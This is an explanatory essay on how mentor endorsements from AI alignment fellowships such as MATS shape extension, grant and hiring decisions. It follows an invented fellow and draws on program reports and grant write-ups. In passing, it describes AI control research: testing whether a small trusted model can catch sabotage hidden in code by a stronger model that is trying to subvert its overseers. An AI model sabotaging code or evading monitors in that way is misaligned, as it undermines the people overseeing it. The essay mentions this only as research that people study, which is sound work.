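# Mentor endorsements from alignment fellowships as evidence in hiring and grantmaking

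## What a mentor endorsement is, and the decisions it feeds

A mentor endorsement is a statement by an established researcher that someone they have supervised should receive funding, a longer placement or a job. It can be a score on a form, a letter or a short phone call. In AI alignment, which tries to make advanced AI systems act as people intend and keep them from doing serious harm, many endorsements come from fellowships. A fellowship places someone new to research, or new to alignment research, with a working researcher for a few months. Afterwards the fellow needs money or a position, and the people who can offer either often want to know what the mentor thought.

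### How a fellowship works

One of the largest programs is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit. It takes about 300 fellows a year, according to its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). The next cohort runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027, in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes 12 weeks of full-time research, for which each fellow receives $1,600 a week, housing and an office.

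Every fellow joins a stream, a group that works on one research agenda under one mentor or a small team of mentors. Applicants and streams rank each other before MATS makes its offers. During the program, fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more frequent contact by message. A research manager on the MATS staff also meets most fellows weekly to help with planning and stalled projects. Fellows traditionally write a research plan midway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

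MATS calls the fellow's project independent, but the degree of independence varies widely between mentors. MATS (2025) warned applicants that mentors differ in how much they influence the choice of project, whether they attend to details or to strategy, and how available they are. In the mentors' stream descriptions that MATS published for autumn 2026, one mentor proposes about five projects and expects the fellow to take full ownership of the one they pick. Another puts fellows into teams of two or three, gives them a predefined list of projects, and tells them not to expect to work on their own ideas. A third assigns the direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow.

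The extension phase follows the 12 weeks and offers a further 6 or 12 months of research with a stipend and continued mentorship. About three quarters of fellows go on to it, and MATS (2026) estimates that it makes up around 60% of the total time fellows spend in the program. The decision at the end of the twelfth week therefore determines more research time than the original admission did.

Other programs follow a similar pattern. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* brings fellows to its Berkeley research center to work with senior mentors for five months. Anthropic runs a four-month program in which its researchers pitch projects and fellows choose among them. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship, from September 2026 to February 2027, in which outside researchers work with OpenAI mentors on a paper, benchmark or dataset.

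### Four occasions for a verdict

Marta, an invented fellow, has a master's degree in physics, three years of work as a software engineer and no publications. MATS places her in a stream on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if the system is trying to subvert its overseers. She and two other fellows spend the 12 weeks on a project that her mentor proposed, which tests whether a small, trusted model can spot sabotage in code written by a stronger model.

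The first decision a mentor's endorsement feeds is whether a fellow gets an extension. MATS requires a strong project and the mentor's endorsement, and it adds a double-blind review of the work from the first 12 weeks. In recent cohorts, about 80% of the fellows who applied got in. Marta probably has no chance if her mentor declines to endorse her, while an endorsement puts her in a large group, most of whom succeed. MATS expects fellows in this phase to work with high autonomy, so the mentor is in effect forecasting how she will do with less supervision than she has had. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* explains that mentors also score fellows under four headings, which do not include autonomy: domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment".

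Suppose Marta finishes the extension and wants six months to pursue an idea of her own. Former MATS fellows have paid for such periods with grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, among others. Individuals who apply through Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* send a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a budget, a short resume, a transcript and answers to a few further questions. Letters of reference are not required, but the funder may ask for more information and may share the application with outside advisors. In a small field, one of those advisors could easily be Marta's mentor or someone who knows him. The grantmaker would then hear his opinion without her having asked for it, and would give it considerable weight compared with her short proposal and statement.

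Mentors can also be funders. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team runs a MATS stream in which fellows help investigate grants. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists earlier mentorship programs and co-authorship of relevant papers among the kinds of background the team looks for. A completed fellowship therefore counts in an applicant's favor before any mentor has commented on it.

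If Marta applies for a job instead, the employer will want to speak to the mentor or send him questions. Alignment programs already handle references this way for their own admissions. MATS sends referees a form with its own questions instead of asking for a letter, and OpenAI requires contact details for referees. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* checks references at the same stage as a coding test, before any work trial. A mentor writing a letter picks the topics and can leave out a weakness, which is harder to do when someone asks about it directly. But the employer also needs to know how Marta will do under a different lead on a different problem, which the mentor has never observed.

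Finally, the mentor's own team may hire her. Anthropic reports that over 35% of the fellows in its past cohorts joined the company full-time. Among Astra's former fellows, Aryan Bhatt says that working closely with his mentor Buck Shlegeris led to his job at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, where he now runs a team. Michael Chen worked with METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, during Astra and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Programs choose the testimonials they print, so these two cases show only that the route exists. In a direct hire, the mentor doesn't have to write an endorsement for a stranger. The offer itself reflects the mentor's judgment of the fellow, and the mentor bears the consequences if that judgment is wrong. The lack of an offer is harder to interpret, because a team may want to hire a fellow and not be allowed to. MATS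 interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that internal headcount limits kept some larger organizations from growing, even where they had the capacity to take people on.

The mentor might use the same warm sentence on all four occasions, although the people who hear it are trying to predict different things. An extension mostly continues a situation the mentor knows firsthand, while a grant for solo work ends the mentor's involvement, including the weekly hour of advice that may have kept the project on course.

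### Why the verdict weighs most for people with short records

An employer considering a researcher ten years into a career can read her papers, see which of them she led, and call several people who have worked with her. Marta can offer little of this, and the fellowships deliberately recruit people like her. Anthropic tells applicants that they need no PhD, no previous experience in machine learning and no published papers. MATS does not require prior work in AI safety. A few months of research do not always fill the gap. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 program, MATS reported that "publication record" was still an obstacle for over 60% of fellows when the program ended.

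When a fellowship does produce a paper, outsiders have trouble telling who deserves credit for what. Fellows in the MATS stream that Anthropic's researchers run usually end up as first or co-first authors. The mentor who pitched a project remains the main decision-maker at its key milestones, and co-mentors may join and comment throughout. In Marta's case, three fellows will share the paper, on a question that none of them chose. A reader can judge whether the experiments are sound, but not which fellow thought of the experiment that made the result convincing or whether the mentor suggested it in a meeting, while the mentor knows at least part of the answer.

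Marta's employment history does not help much. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports on conversations with more than ten hiring managers, who mainly struggled to find people who can own and lead work independently. As evidence of this ability, they look for years of professional experience or a few impressive projects. Marta's experience was in software, and her one research project had a supervisor, so neither is strong evidence that she can lead research independently.

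Her original application would not settle the question either. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave, and found that features of the application accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings across three cohorts. Mentors may learn a great deal about a fellow that no application contains, or their ratings may be too noisy for anything to predict well. The figures fit both explanations, and they would look low in any case because only people who had passed selection received a rating.

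Employers have a further reason to rely on the mentor. The people MATS interviewed said that few senior researchers have time to supervise, so a bad hire does more harm and organizations look for recruits who need little guidance. They valued having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, above credentials, interviews and even publications. MATS wrote up these interviews and describes its account as a synthesis of impressions, and its own business is to give mentors this kind of experience with candidates. The reasoning is still plausible, because an employer with no time to correct a new colleague's mistakes has good reason to ask someone who has already seen what mistakes that person makes.

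### What the praise can refer to

The MATS interviewees distinguished ordinary academic recommendations from calibrated ones, which come from someone whose standards the reader knows. Suppose the head of a research team has already hired two fellows from Marta's mentor. The mentor described one as "very good" and the other as the strongest he had worked with, and after a year the team head agrees with that order. When the mentor now calls Marta "very good", the team head knows roughly how good he means. She would learn almost nothing from the same phrase if it came from Marta's old physics professor; as one interviewee complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Constellation requires at least two references and encourages applicants to include one from its own network, presumably because its staff will know how to interpret that person's praise. Mentors need time to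 develop these standards. The summer 2025 MATS cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, fewer than two fellows per mentor, so a first-time mentor may have almost nobody to compare Marta with.

Research taste is the ability to choose promising questions, scope them, and know when to drop them. Marta's team has a monitor that catches nearly all the sabotage in its test set, and the obvious next step is a month of larger experiments. She suspects that the monitor is reacting to a quirk in how the sabotaged code is formatted. She spends an afternoon removing the quirk, finds that the detection rate collapses, and persuades the team to abandon the larger experiments. A fellow who programs as well as Marta but has less taste would have gone ahead with those experiments and run them well.

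A fellow can show this kind of taste within a project that someone else designed. Independent judgment also requires the ability to choose and defend a research direction without the mentor's guidance, even when the mentor disagrees. Marta would show it if she concluded that small monitors cannot catch the kinds of sabotage that matter most, proposed a different project, and held to her position when her mentor disagreed, for reasons that a third researcher could follow and check. She would not have to be right. Some of the organizations in the MATS interviews doubted that a three-month project is long enough to distinguish researchers who can work this way from those who do well only under close supervision.

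Agenda fit is how closely a fellow's interests, methods and beliefs match the mentor's program. In the autumn 2026 stream descriptions, Redwood Research wants fast experimenters and strategists for work on control. The mentors of another stream work on shard theory, an account of how trained systems come to have values, and want theory-minded fellows to help formalize it. Marta likes quick experiments and thinks control is urgent, so she could get an enthusiastic endorsement from the Redwood mentors and a lukewarm one from the shard theorists, though her ability would be the same in both streams. Fit is useful to a mentor who is hiring for his own team, but a funder who wants to know whether she can find a good problem by herself learns much less from it.

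Suppose this funder, who has never met Marta, receives an email in which her mentor writes, "I strongly recommend this person." The mentor may have seen her do an afternoon's work that overturned a month's plan. He may also write the same sentence about every fellow who finishes a project, or value her mainly because she shares his view of the field. What should the funder conclude about how she will do on her own?

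## How much funders, labs and programs rely on it

Several institutions that receive mentor endorsements have said publicly how much they let the mentor decide. MATS has done so most often, because it has to tell each new cohort how to get into the extension phase. Its rule has changed since 2024 and now gives the mentor more say.

### The extension rule at MATS

MATS decided which fellows from its winter 2023–24 cohort could continue based on the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the fellow's research plan, and whether the fellow had secured independent funding, according to the program's retrospective (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues). Ten former fellows graded the plans, with 40 of the 100 points for the argument that the project would reduce a risk from AI and another 40 for the planned work. The funding typically came from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. MATS also valued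 the funder's decision as evidence, because someone outside the program had evaluated the research. Of the 50 fellows who applied to continue, MATS accepted 36, and two were still waiting for an answer when the retrospective came out.

Under this rule, Marta would have had to convince her mentor, a grantmaker, and a former fellow reading her plan. The grantmaker could have turned her down even if her mentor was very pleased.

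Grantmakers may well have consulted mentors before deciding whether to fund fellows. In its FAQ as of December 2025, MATS told fellows that its executive and "likely funders" would request the mentor's endorsement and "usually defer to their judgment". That wording is probably older, since the FAQ mixes dates from different cohorts and still includes an instruction for fellows to find their own money. MATS was also describing what it expected funders to do, and funders might have described it differently. If MATS was right, the mentor's opinion counted twice, once with MATS and once with the funder.

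A funder who defers to mentors can fund many more weak projects. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 fellows have projects that do not deserve more money, and their mentors endorse 60 of them. A funder who evaluates those 60 proposals without consulting the mentors, and rejects half, would fund 30. A funder who follows the mentor's endorsement in four cases out of five, and evaluates the rest independently with the same accuracy, would fund 54. MATS would see an outside evaluation in both cases, but would learn very little from the second.

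By March 2025, MATS no longer listed outside funding among its criteria for the extension. It told applicants that its decisions rested "largely" on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan (MATS, 2025). In January 2026, MATS widened the review to the milestones of the whole 12-week program, which in the past have been the research plan and a poster at the closing symposium. The current FAQ lists the project, the endorsement and unspecified "other supplementary information". Fellows also need their mentor's endorsement to work remotely during the extension.

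MATS now arranges extension funding itself. The extension stipend for the autumn 2026 cohort is $7,680 a month (MATS, 2026), so a 12-month extension is worth about $92,000 before any housing or computing costs. In its older FAQ, MATS told fellows they would be accountable for their progress "to external funders". The current FAQ still tells fellows they will be accountable but doesn't specify to whom.

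This arrangement loses two benefits of a separate funder, at least one who read the proposal properly. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund had to compare funding Marta for six months with every other use of the fund's money, including grants to people who had never done a fellowship, while MATS compares her with other fellows. The grantmaker also had no program to run. MATS's staff and mentors have reasons to want fellows to continue, which can affect borderline decisions even when everyone is honest.

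The double-blind review makes up for part of the loss. Reviewers who don't know whose work they are reading cannot defer to the mentor, which makes them stricter in one respect than a funder who phones him, though in a field this small a reviewer may guess the stream from the topic. But the plan and poster they review are both based on a project that Marta's mentor proposed. A favorable review would show that the project is sound, but MATS still depends mainly on the mentor, and on anything her research manager has noticed, to judge whether she can continue it with less help.

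The acceptance rate rose slightly, from 72% of applicants in 2024 to about 80% in recent cohorts, but the share of all fellows who continue rose more. In 2024, the 36 accepted fellows made up 57% of a cohort of 63. MATS reported in January 2026 that about 75% of fellows continue, and it advertises over 80% for autumn 2026. If 80% of applicants are accepted and 75% of the cohort continues, more than 90% of fellows must be applying, compared with 79% in 2024. These are rounded figures from different cohorts, but they suggest that the old funding requirement kept some fellows from applying. Those fellows now apply to MATS with their mentor's endorsement and don't have to write a grant application.

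### What employers say they look for

The claim that employers trust mentors above other evidence rests mainly on 23 interviews that MATS held in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman conducted and analyzed all of them and wrote the report. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field and included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviewees were team or program leads, founders or hiring staff. The interviews were mostly about technical safety work, and Teichman warns that his observations on governance roles come from fewer conversations. He gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how many interviewees put references first.

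Teichman calls direct collaboration with a calibrated reference "the dominant hiring signal", which covers both having worked with the candidate and having a trusted colleague's endorsement. If employers insist on having worked with Marta themselves, she has a real chance only at her mentor's organization and among its close collaborators, but if they accept a trusted colleague's word, her mentor can get her considered anywhere that people trust him. The shortage of supervisors described earlier would explain either preference.

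The value of a mentor's endorsement also depends on the job. Technical research teams currently prefer people who can run experiments quickly on an established agenda, and a mentor can see much of this ability in 12 weeks. The companies that build the most advanced models also need engineers to put safety techniques into their products, but they fill those jobs largely from their own staff. A fellow with no experience of a company's systems is at a disadvantage for these jobs, even with an excellent endorsement.

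MATS has a stake in the finding. The report moves directly from it to the "crucial role" of fellowships in hiring and ends with an appeal for donations. That is a reason to look at what other people heard when they asked similar organizations, though it doesn't make the finding false.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes 2025) summarizes a survey by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, of people who ran organizations working on making advanced AI go well. They strongly emphasized public work, such as projects, blog posts and useful tools, because employers need to know that an applicant can do the job. They also recommended going to events and getting to know people. Several thought a short course or a fellowship could give someone with one to three years of relevant experience enough background on AI, though not for technical research, which is where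 most MATS fellows are headed. Barnes doesn't mention references, and neither does BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, in its account of what hiring managers want. Besides the independence and track record already mentioned, BlueDot's interviewees wanted candidates who care about the problem.

This silence is only limited evidence that references matter little to employers. 80,000 Hours asked whom organizations want to hire, how people can build skills and which qualities are hard to find, and "a good reference" does not answer any of those questions. A manager who advises strangers to publish their work may still call a candidate's mentor before making an offer. The advice to get to know people also suggests that personal knowledge of a candidate carries some weight. But the two accounts do show that employers name other evidence when nobody asks them about references,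 so the evidence does not support the word "dominant" for the field as a whole.

BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours also have their own interests. BlueDot Impact calls a lack of context the biggest barrier for capable newcomers and recommends its own free 30-hour course, and 80,000 Hours directs readers to its job board. Neither they nor MATS observed an employer choosing between candidates. The MATS finding is most plausible for a small technical team that already knows the mentor and cannot spare anyone to train a new colleague.

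The fellows who got extensions in 2024 provide a rough test of how much an endorsement counts in hiring. Rocket and colleagues report that, midway through the main program, mentors judged that 23 of 56 fellows could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team within a year if they wanted one. About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of the 36 extension fellows. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, many as independent researchers, and three were unemployed. Most had hoped to join a leading AI lab. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded, although one person joined a lab in a technical role outside safety.

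Mentors had endorsed these fellows, and the program had accepted them under its stricter rule. The comparison is loose because half of the group did not respond, the 18 may include few of the 23 whom the mentors had in mind, and MATS points out that more people wanted safety jobs than there were jobs. Even so, endorsements that were good enough for the extension did not get these fellows through the labs' own hiring process in 2024, and their mentors seem to have expected more.

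### Fellowships that labs run themselves

When the mentor works for the employer, far more fellows end up with a job. Anthropic says over 35% of past fellows were hired full-time, which is roughly in line with press coverage. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reported that between 25% and 50% of fellows in earlier cohorts received offers, and that Anthropic guarantees nobody a job. The two figures measure different things, since some people decline offers. OpenAI cannot have a comparable number yet, because its pilot fellowship runs until February 2027.

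The published 35% hiring rate doesn't measure how much weight Anthropic gives a mentor's endorsement, because that depends on how many fellows the mentors recommended. If they recommended 40% and the company hired nearly all of those, their opinion almost decided who was hired. If they recommended 90%, most of the fellows they backed did not join, either because the company chose others or because the fellows preferred to go elsewhere.

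Anthropic's hiring rate is also higher because it advertises the fellowship to people who would be interested in a full-time role, so the cohort leans toward those who would accept one. And after watching someone for four months, a lab has their code and the opinion of everyone who shared an office with them, which is much more to go on than a recommendation. A funder reading a mentor's email about an applicant has none of this. The high rate at Anthropic is therefore good evidence that labs value having worked with someone, but weak evidence that they would act on an outside mentor's praise.

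### What the Long-Term Future Fund disclosed

In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 42 fellows asked the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for their extension, and 30 of them (71%) got the money. From May 2023 to March 2024, the fund approved 159 of 672 applications (23.7%), excluding those it rejected at the first look, according to its report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. Including those rejections lowers the rate to 19.3%. The MATS fellows' approval rate was about three times the 23.7% figure. Their mentors may be part of the reason, but the approval rates alone don't establish this.

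The comparison cannot support that conclusion. MATS had already selected these fellows, accepting 15% of 429 applicants, whereas anyone could apply to the fund. Fellows also had unusual help with the application. MATS based its research-plan assignment on the fund's form, and Thomas Larsen, one of the fund's grantmakers, gave fellows a workshop on how the fund made decisions. At the start of the program 69% of fellows felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. A well-prepared applicant with no mentor would probably have beaten the average too.

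The two samples also overlap. The extension began on April 1, 2024, the day after the fund's reporting period closed, so many of the 42 are presumably among the 672. If all of them are, everyone else's success rate was 129 in 630, or 20.5%, and the gap is slightly wider than it first appears.

The overall rate is also a poor baseline because it changed so much for reasons unrelated to references. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the fund had approved 50.0% of applications over the preceding 16 months, again excluding early rejections. Applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023 while money was getting short, and the fund raised its bar. Compared with that earlier 50%, a 71% rate for such a carefully selected group would hardly need explaining.

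Most importantly, nearly all of the 42 probably had their mentor's support, since they needed it for the extension. Isolating the effect of an endorsement would require comparing fellows with similar proposals but different endorsements. The data for this may exist, since MATS asked mentors to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly each fellow should receive further support from MATS or grantmakers, and the fund knows whom it paid.

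The fund's managers also explained some grants individually, and these explanations show the deference more clearly. In the 2023 report, Oliver Habryka describes a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy that covered half of her stipend for two years. Kosoy works on the learning-theoretic agenda, which uses the mathematics of learning to study alignment. Habryka had engaged relatively little with its core, found it technically dense, and knew nobody who could explain it to him simply. He had a fair number of positive references, and he thought Kosoy's comments in online discussions showed a deep understanding of the problem. He wrote that he was "substantially deferring to other people" in predicting what the research would achieve, and that he did not particularly trust his own specific predictions.

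Kosoy was an established researcher with her own agenda, not a fellow endorsed by a mentor. But a grantmaker reading a fellow's proposal on an equally technical subject is in Habryka's position, with fewer online discussions to consult. Kosoy was also a MATS mentor in winter 2023–24. If she recommends a fellow who has worked on her agenda, a grantmaker who took the quality of her research on trust will have to take the fellow's on trust too. Her endorsement is then only as reliable as the references that once supported her.

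For another grant in the same report, Habryka relied on his own reading. He recommended $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, although he strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Turner's alignment work. He had followed the research closely enough to judge that Turner did it well and that it had produced more insight than he had expected from the approach. He did not cite references as a reason. These are only two grants by one manager, but they suggest that funders rely most on references when they cannot evaluate the work themselves, which is also when they are least able to notice that a reference is wrong.

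Linchuan Zhang similarly admits that he "had to defer to our advisors more than I would have liked" on a $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnology. He asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked that person's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Zhang picked both advisers himself, so their agreement is stronger evidence than two letters from people the applicant had chosen. He thought that, on what he called reasonable assumptions, this might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, but much of his confidence still came from the two advisers.

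The fund also used MATS fellows as a benchmark. When it considered paying $40,680 toward Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, the managers compared him with the MATS graduates who only just qualified for funding. They thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at generating strategic directions independently, but noted that he might get less alignment-relevant mentorship than a fellow in the extension phase. So the managers saw a mentor as a source of continuing help, which they were partly paying for, and did not assume that a MATS graduate could set a direction alone.

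The fund generally leaned toward paying for a project when one manager was very excited about it and the others were more neutral, on the theory that enthusiasm is a better guide to the rare big successes than consensus. A mentor therefore did not have to persuade the whole committee. If a phone call with the mentor convinced one manager that Marta was exceptional, that could have been enough, provided that the others had no serious objection.

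### Where the grant decisions have moved

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* in August 2026 that they were stepping back and closing the fund. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, opened the same day. The new fund started with a seed grant of about $1 million, according to EA Funds, which ran the old fund and runs the new one. It accepts applications from individuals and plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds.

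Coefficient Giving, the other likely source of money for someone in Marta's position, does not ask for letters. It may interview an applicant briefly by video. For several weeks from May 2026, it evaluated these applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs similar grants, but kept the final decision. Staff at both organizations, as well as any outside adviser, could therefore form a view of Marta, and it is hard to tell from the list of required documents how much her mentor's opinion counts.

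The old fund's managers moved almost all of their applications, where they had permission, to a new platform, Lightcone Commons. The Long-Term Future Fund explains that evaluators there rank projects in order of priority, and each funder chooses which evaluators to defer to and in what proportion. The first round is expected to pay out between $15 million and $25 million. Habryka had to disclose his deference in a write-up, whereas a funder on this platform sets it openly as a number. This is more transparent and lets funders spread their trust over several people, but it doesn't show them where the evaluators got their opinions. If two evaluators both rank Marta highly after talking to her mentor, a funder who gives each of them half the weight is still relying on that mentor's account of 12 weeks.

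## Tracing how the mentor and the fellow were chosen

A mentor's account of Marta deserves more weight if competent people chose him as a mentor and if he chose her from strong applicants. MATS has published how it picks mentors, so a reader can check much of this. In a post about the winter 2024–25 cohort, written mainly by Daniel Filan, MATS described a "chain of trust" in which staff select advisors, advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their projects. MATS's staff cannot be experts in every branch of AI safety, so they give some input at each step but mostly defer to someone who knows more about that decision.

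### From 100 possible advisors to one fellow

The staff narrowed a list of about 100 possible advisors to about 30 and invited them all, and twelve were available. They worked at nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, think tanks and grantmaking organizations, and most covered several fields. Six worked on control and six on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, but only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents and their goals. The advisors supply expertise that the staff lack, but their blind spots are hard to correct later. If all twelve miss a flaw in a line of research, the mentors and fellows who have chosen to work on it are unlikely to point out the flaw.

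The advisors rated 87 prospective mentors from 1 to 10, mostly judging people in fields they knew. They could also say how confident they were, how many fellows each person should have, and whether they had a conflict of interest. The median applicant had four reviewers, and all but one had at least three. MATS's rule of thumb was to accept anyone rated 7 or higher. It also took some people rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected its sample of advisors was biased. It accepted one researcher who came forward after the numbers should have been final, because that person was very prominent in the field.

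MATS selected 38 mentors. It took 11 of the 18 applicants in oversight and control but only 7 of the 24 in interpretability. Equal numbers of advisors worked on control and on interpretability, so the advisors apparently did not just favor their own subjects. However, interpretability had accounted for 52% of the presentations in winter 2023–24, and Rocket and colleagues announced afterwards that MATS would reduce the field's dominance. An interpretability researcher rated 6 may therefore have lost a place to someone with a lower rating in a rarer field.

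A mentor's place in the program shows that several specialists thought well of him and his research, or that MATS wanted more work like his. It shows much less about how well he judges people. Advisors could consider his record as a mentor if they knew it. For returning mentors, MATS also used ratings from fellows and research managers to decide how many fellows each would get. But fellows can enjoy working with a mentor who judges people poorly, and MATS does not describe checking how a mentor's past recommendations turned out.

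MATS lets mentors choose the fellows because it considers them the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Each applicant is therefore assessed closely by someone who would have to work with her, but being able to contribute to one project is a narrower qualification than being a good researcher. How much say fellows have over their project varies by stream. MATS's *Autumn 2026* includes a biosecurity mentor who lets fellows define their own project if the mentor agrees to it. Marta's mentor proposed her project, so the topic of her paper is evidence of his research taste, not hers.

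An advisor's error in rating a mentor can affect which fellows are chosen and endorsed. Suppose one of four advisors overrates Marta's mentor by two points because she admires an old paper of his. His average rises by half a point, say from 6.6 to 7.1, and he gets in without anyone having to argue that he adds variety. He picks three fellows who share the ideas in that paper, and 12 weeks later he endorses the ones who carried them out well. A funder who sees a MATS mentor praising a MATS fellow may count this as two favorable judgments, even though Marta was selected by her mentor, whose own selection depended on the advisor who overrated him.

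Results could eventually reveal such a mistake, but the people who made it help define what counts as a good result. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that MATS looks at where fellows find jobs and asks the mentor selection committee which organizations are best. He also mentioned citations and the funding that alumni's organizations attract, two measures that depend less on the committee.

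The cohort an endorsement comes from also matters, because MATS has changed how it chooses mentors. In 2022 Kidd chose them himself, mostly people whose writing had influenced him or who spent time in the office where he worked. He later came to see this as an arbitrary way to steer a field. In winter 2023–24 MATS's executives chose the mentors, with advice from trusted experts. For the latest round Kidd described, apparently the one for summer 2026, 30 advisors reviewed 275 mentor applicants. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40%. Staff then chose among the rest, using past ratings for returning mentors and a list of research agendas they wanted to support for new ones. About half of the accepted mentors came from this middle group, so the staff's own views now strongly affect who becomes a mentor.

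### Whether readers should know who the advisors are

At first, MATS did not name the twelve advisors and published only how many worked in each field and what kinds of organization they came from. A commenter objected that outsiders could not judge the process from this, since having worked at a large AI lab is little evidence of a person's judgment. The commenter argued that names would let readers form their own view and create "concrete points of accountability".

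MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent, and that people rate colleagues more honestly when they don't fear reprisals. It compared the process to anonymous peer review, with MATS and its main funders as the journal editors everyone relies on. The commenter answered that anonymous review is a recent invention with a poor record, and suggested letting advisors choose whether to be public. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisors, including Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez and Lee Sharkey. The other two declined to be named.

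MATS's argument for confidentiality is convincing for individual ratings, because an advisor who gives a colleague 4 out of 10 may need that colleague's help next month. It is weaker for the list of names, since most of the advisors turned out not to mind being named. The names are also useful because they let readers see that two of the advisors, Nanda and Sharkey, had been MATS mentors the winter before. MATS ignored any ratings that advisors gave themselves, but a group that includes recent mentors may still prefer candidates whose work is similar to their own.

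The commenter's objection still applies to particular decisions. If Marta's mentor turns out to be a poor judge of people, no outsider can find out who gave him a high rating. The comparison with journal editors also does not settle who supervises the editors. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of MATS, trusts the process and that MATS does not consult the funder about which mentors to take.

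### What admission says by itself

MATS admitted 15% of applicants overall in winter 2023–24, but admission rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Fellows chosen by the most and least selective mentors can describe the fellowship identically on a resume.

A low acceptance rate does not necessarily mean a better fellow. A famous mentor might receive 114 applications, a hundred of them from people with no relevant background, and take three people, or 2.6%. Another mentor, who works on a difficult branch of mathematics, might receive nine applications, all from people with doctorates in it, and also take three. His fellows may have faced harder competition, even though his rate is 33%. A funder therefore has to ask who applied as well as how many, and the mentor can usually answer briefly.

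Mentors also looked for different skills. That winter MATS paid an outside company to test applicants' programming, but could afford to test only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Of the accepted fellows, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants, so admission was some evidence of programming ability. But a disproportionate share of the accepted fellows with lower scores came from two mentors. One of these mentors rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect one, and later wished that the applicants had more programming experience. A reader who assumed that every MATS fellow programs well would have been wrong most often about these two mentors' fellows.

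One applicant's experience in 2024 shows how much mentors can disagree. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with twelve of that cohort's 40 mentors and offers from five, both unusually high numbers. The other seven may have had no room left or preferred someone else, but an equally good candidate who had applied only to those seven would not have become a MATS fellow.

Admission is the strongest evidence about fellows in streams like Nanda's, where applicants first go through a trial. He accepted 30 people into a month of remote training in winter 2023–24 and kept ten. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) planned a five-week online phase for about 32 people, of whom about eight would continue. Kidd says that Nanda also gives applicants a work test of about ten hours. By the time Nanda admits a fellow, he has compared several weeks of that person's work with that of about two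 dozen applicants who did not get through. A mentor who relies on written answers and an interview knows far less when admitting a fellow.

MATS's admission rate has fallen since 2024, and MATS now tells applicants that it selects about 4% to 7% of them. The drop alone is weak evidence of fellows' quality, because the rate also falls when more unsuitable people apply. The new central tests are better evidence. For winter 2027, MATS gives every applicant a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track, which covers experimental work, then take one or two standardized assessments of research taste and technical skill before mentors review their applications. All fellows in this track will therefore have met a common minimum, whichever mentor chose them. In the other tracks, applicants who pass the first stage go straight to the streams, so admission will continue to depend more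 on the individual mentor.

MATS also lists "credible references" among the traits of the strongest applicants and contacts referees for some of them. Admission may therefore partly reflect an earlier endorsement. If Marta got in largely because a former research supervisor praised her, a funder who later hears from that supervisor should not treat her admission as separate confirmation.

### Many willing mentors, few familiar ones

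The 87 researchers who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 wanted 223 fellows in total. MATS expected to take 80 fellows and took 77, because some mentors accepted fewer than it offered them. The number of willing mentors has grown quickly since then. MATS's *Summer 2025* records 115 mentor applicants, and SPAR, a part-time remote program, offered more than 130 mentored projects in spring 2026. Kidd estimated that at least 100 of the mentors MATS turned down were good enough for him to recommend to other programs.

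Yet the employers MATS interviewed said they had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, and Kidd called mentorship the main bottleneck in the same conversation in which he described rejecting most of the applicants. These statements could all be true if there are plenty of mentors in general but too few whose standards employers and funders already know.

The growth of MATS supports this. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists seven mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100.

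| Cohort | Prospective mentors | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 7 | 31 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | – | 23 | 63 | 2.7 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 87 | 38 | 77 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | about 275 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

The last row is uncertain. Kidd said that MATS rejected about 80% of the 275, which would leave about 55 mentors. MATS does not explain why the page's count differs, but the page may count every researcher in streams where several mentors share an application. Because these mentors share applications, the last column also understates how many fellows some of them see.

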